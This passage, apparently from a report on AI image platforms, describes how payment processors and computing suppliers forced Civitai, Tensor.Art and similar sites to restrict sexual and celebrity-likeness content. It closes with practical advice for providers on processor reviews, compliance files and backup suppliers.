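Many Civitai users responded to the May 2025 bans by moving their models to Tensor.Art, a similar site with a tool for importing models from Civitai. These imports led to similar problems for Tensor.Art. Seven weeks after Civitai lost card payments, Tensor.Art announced that it would restrict sexual content and models of real celebrities within 72 hours, and it also switched off the import tool.

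404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (2025) reported that the site blamed its restrictions on requirements from credit card organisations and from regulators in several countries. The site called the restrictions temporary and asked creators to label harmless models so that it would not remove them by mistake. But in November 2025 the company made its main site entirely safe for work and moved adult content to TensorHub, a separate paid service. The company and a competitor adopted nearly the same arrangement within weeks of each other.

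Tensor.Art's experience shows that a provider can take on another company's risk by importing its users and files. A host that gains thousands of models in the weeks after a competitor's ban should find out what the competitor banned before publishing those models.

### OctoML and the suppliers of computing

A computing supplier can stop a service even faster than a payment processor can. OctoML, which generated Civitai's images on rented Amazon servers, blocked nudity within days of 404 Media publishing its investigation on 5 December 2023. Soon afterwards, it stopped working with Civitai.

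Civitai told its users to complain to OctoML and looked for a replacement. Four days after the investigation appeared, it had found a possible new supplier and told users that sexual images might return the next day. Civitai took nearly five months to find another payment processor. Many companies rent out GPUs, and they have no shared rulebook like the one that Visa and Mastercard impose on banks.

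OctoML's departure may have made the service less safe for a time. Civitai lost OctoML's image filter and did not start scanning everything its generator made until at least the autumn of 2024. It did keep its own add-on, introduced on the day of the investigation, that steered the model away from drawing children whenever a prompt had a mature theme. A supplier's filter is useful as a second check, but a provider that relies on it alone loses its protection when the contract ends.

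Model suppliers can withdraw too, as Stability AI did over sexual content, and others have left for reasons unrelated to abuse. Civitai retired OpenAI's Sora 2 in October 2026 after OpenAI shut down the interface. Civitai also redirected requests for an old OpenAI image model to a newer version. This is convenient for customers, but the new model may respond differently to the same prompt, so staff should rerun the filter tests before switching.

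### What the pressure achieved

Civitai makes a useful comparison because journalists, voluntary pledges and suppliers all tried to change the same company.

| Pressure on Civitai | What changed | How long it took | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own rule against mature images of real people | It could remove such images from its pages | In place throughout | Users could download the models and make the images elsewhere |
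| Press investigation, December 2023 | Filters for some celebrities' names and for children in mature images | Days | Other celebrities' names still worked |
| OctoML, December 2023 | No nudity, then no service | Days | A possible replacement appeared the same week |
| Safety by Design pledge, from April 2024 | Scanning of all generated pictures | Up to nine months | No verified hash list a year later |
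| Payment processors, 2025 | New forbidden categories; a ban on all real people | Hours for the categories, about four months for the ban | Adult content continued without card payments |

The payment processors brought about the broadest change. Reporters had documented sexual fakes made with Civitai's models since the summer of 2023, but the models stayed online until the company's income was at risk. However, Maiberg notes that Civitai also cited new laws, and the US Take It Down Act became law the same week as the likeness ban.

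Most of the processors' other demands had little to do with CSAM or NCII. A ban on pictures of diapers, for example, does not protect a woman whose face someone has used to train a LoRA. The January demand was even less targeted, because it would have treated a drawing of two fictional adults the same as a sexual fake of a real person.

Press reports also had more influence than the table suggests. Payment companies rarely announce why they act, but they read the news, and most of the public evidence about Civitai had come from journalists. Publicity seems to have been most effective when it reached a supplier that had something to lose.

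### Should payment companies regulate content?

Supporters of putting pressure on suppliers say it works quickly and reaches services abroad. A court in San Francisco may have difficulty even delivering papers to the owner of a nudify site in another country, but the site still needs customers who can pay. Hany Farid, an expert on image forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told 404 Media that people should be asking why Visa, Mastercard and PayPal support these services at all. The companies can already refuse to serve them without a new law.

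Payment processors have enforced their rules inconsistently. In September 2023 Stripe was taking payments for Civitai and Mage.Space, another image generator, although Stripe's rules forbade pornography. Mage.Space reserved sexual images for subscribers who paid $4 or $15 a month, so Stripe earned a fee each time someone paid to unlock them. Mage.Space's terms prohibited sexual fakes of real people, but reporters could find them by typing a celebrity's name into the site's search box.

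Five months later, Stripe was still serving both sites. In the meantime, it had cut off WishTender, a wishlist service popular with sex workers that allowed neither nudity nor adult language. Stripe told 404 Media that it does not comment on individual users. If Stripe had applied its own rules to Civitai in 2023, the likeness ban might have come before most of the nearly 15 million downloads of AI models of celebrities.

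Adults who sell lawful sexual content have complained about these policies for years. In The Hill's *Mastercard updates policy for adult content sellers*, Mary Moody, a founding board member of a group for adult industry workers, predicted that the 2021 rules would make work harder for people already hurt by the pandemic. In *MasterCard Inc. Complaint* (2023), a coalition led by the American Civil Liberties Union asked the FTC to investigate the rules as an unfair business practice, arguing that they seriously harmed sex workers and had no demonstrable benefit. The coalition is right that evidence of benefit is scarce, but the rules may still prevent some abuse.

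Pressure from payment processors also affects works that involve no real person. In September 2026 the Japanese site pixivFANBOX, where fans pay artists a monthly subscription, suspended creators over sexual and violent fiction, citing concerns from payment processors. *Japanese artists on pixivFANBOX face suspensions of sexual and violent fiction* (Amber V, 2026) reports that even posts several years old were affected.

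American regulators have begun to examine the banks' role in this. An executive order of August 2025 directed them to address "politicized or unlawful debanking", and a preliminary review found that the nine largest national banks had all restricted some lawful businesses or examined them more closely. *Adult Creators Are Still Losing Bank Accounts* (Mchunu, 2026) describes two performers who lost accounts anyway. One of the banks denied that the customer's profession was the reason, but outsiders cannot check this.

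A fairer system would separate suspected crimes from questions of taste. If a processor has good evidence that a service is selling CSAM or sexual fakes of real people, it should stop payments at once and hear the appeal afterwards. If the content is lawful but the processor does not want to handle it, the processor could publish its rule, name the pages that break it and give the merchant a month to comply or leave. This would take the processor little effort, and small providers would know what to fix. No payment company has given Civitai's users or the public that much explanation.

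### Choosing a processor and preparing for a review

A small provider can avoid surprises by reading the processor's list of prohibited businesses before building the checkout. A general art generator that blocks sexual content can use an ordinary processor. A service that sells adult images should apply to a specialist, describe the product honestly and expect higher fees. It will also need a bank account, which may be no easier to get. Banxta's *Business accounts for adult companies* (2026) looked at the published rules of 138 account providers and found nine that accept adult businesses, all with conditions. Another 58 exclude them, and 68 publish no rule. One of the nine, the Dutch bank Knab, accepts only individual sex workers and refuses companies that make software for adult entertainment.

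A provider with separate clean and adult sites needs to take each site's card payments through that site's own account. Card networks treat mixing them as a serious breach even when the content is lawful, and it could put the company on the shared list of dropped merchants.

The provider should keep a written content policy of a page or two that matches what the product does. OpenDream sold plans for sexual prompts through a processor that forbids pornography, a contradiction that a reviewer could find in minutes. The policy should say what the service forbids, how it detects violations, what happens to offenders and when the policy was last updated.

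Evidence that the policy works is more persuasive than the policy itself. A useful file for a processor would include monthly counts of prompts and images checked, refused and reviewed, the latest filter test results, and a log of how quickly staff handled complaints. A service that removes reported intimate images within 48 hours will meet Mastercard's seven-day limit. The file needs only numbers and descriptions and should never include the images themselves.

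Mastercard can also ask for temporary access to content behind a paywall, according to Corepay's *Mastercard Adult Content Revisions*. The provider can prepare a reviewer's account in advance, with the same filters as a customer's account but no access to anyone's private pictures. Specialist processors may help with the paperwork. For example, Cachapero (2026) reports in *Segpay Forms Partnership With Silverstein Legal* that in July 2026 Segpay began offering its merchants compliance and policy support from a law firm.

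One named person should receive messages from every supplier, with a colleague covering during holidays. That person needs the authority to switch off a feature the same day, because the time allowed may be very short. Tensor.Art gave its users 72 hours, and Civitai's processor left before its own deadline. The provider should also ask each supplier for a named contact who can answer questions about the account, since a general support address may not be enough once payments have stopped.

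### Arranging a second supplier

A second processor helps only if it accepts the same content and a single decision could not close both accounts. Two processors may use the same acquirer, and nearly all processors rely on Visa and Mastercard. Bank transfers depend less on these companies, but customers find them less convenient. The provider should open the second account while its record is still clean and send a few real payments through it each month, since an unused account may not work when it is needed.

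Moving existing subscribers to a new processor also takes planning. When Civitai changed to Paddle in 2024, it transferred most customers' card details within about a week, but people who had used a discontinued payment method had to choose another at renewal. A provider should check that its contract lets it transfer stored card details. Without that right, every subscriber will have to enter a card again, and many won't.

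A service also needs savings in case it loses its payment processor. Suppose it earns $20,000 a month and spends $15,000. If its income fell by 53 per cent for five months, as the number of Civitai's buyers did, it would lose $5,600 a month, or $28,000. That is nearly two months' costs, and it assumes that the replacement processor works from the first day. Processors also often hold back a closed account's balance for several months to cover refunds, so the provider should not count that money as savings. Selling annual memberships in the last days before a cut-off, as Civitai did, brings in cash but creates a year of obligations that a failing company may be unable to meet.

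Computing is easier to duplicate. A developer can package the model and its settings to run at another GPU company, and test this once a month for a few dollars. The prompt filter, output check and ban list should run on servers the developer controls, so that they stay in place when the GPU company changes. The service should stay offline until the replacement is ready and its filters pass the usual tests.
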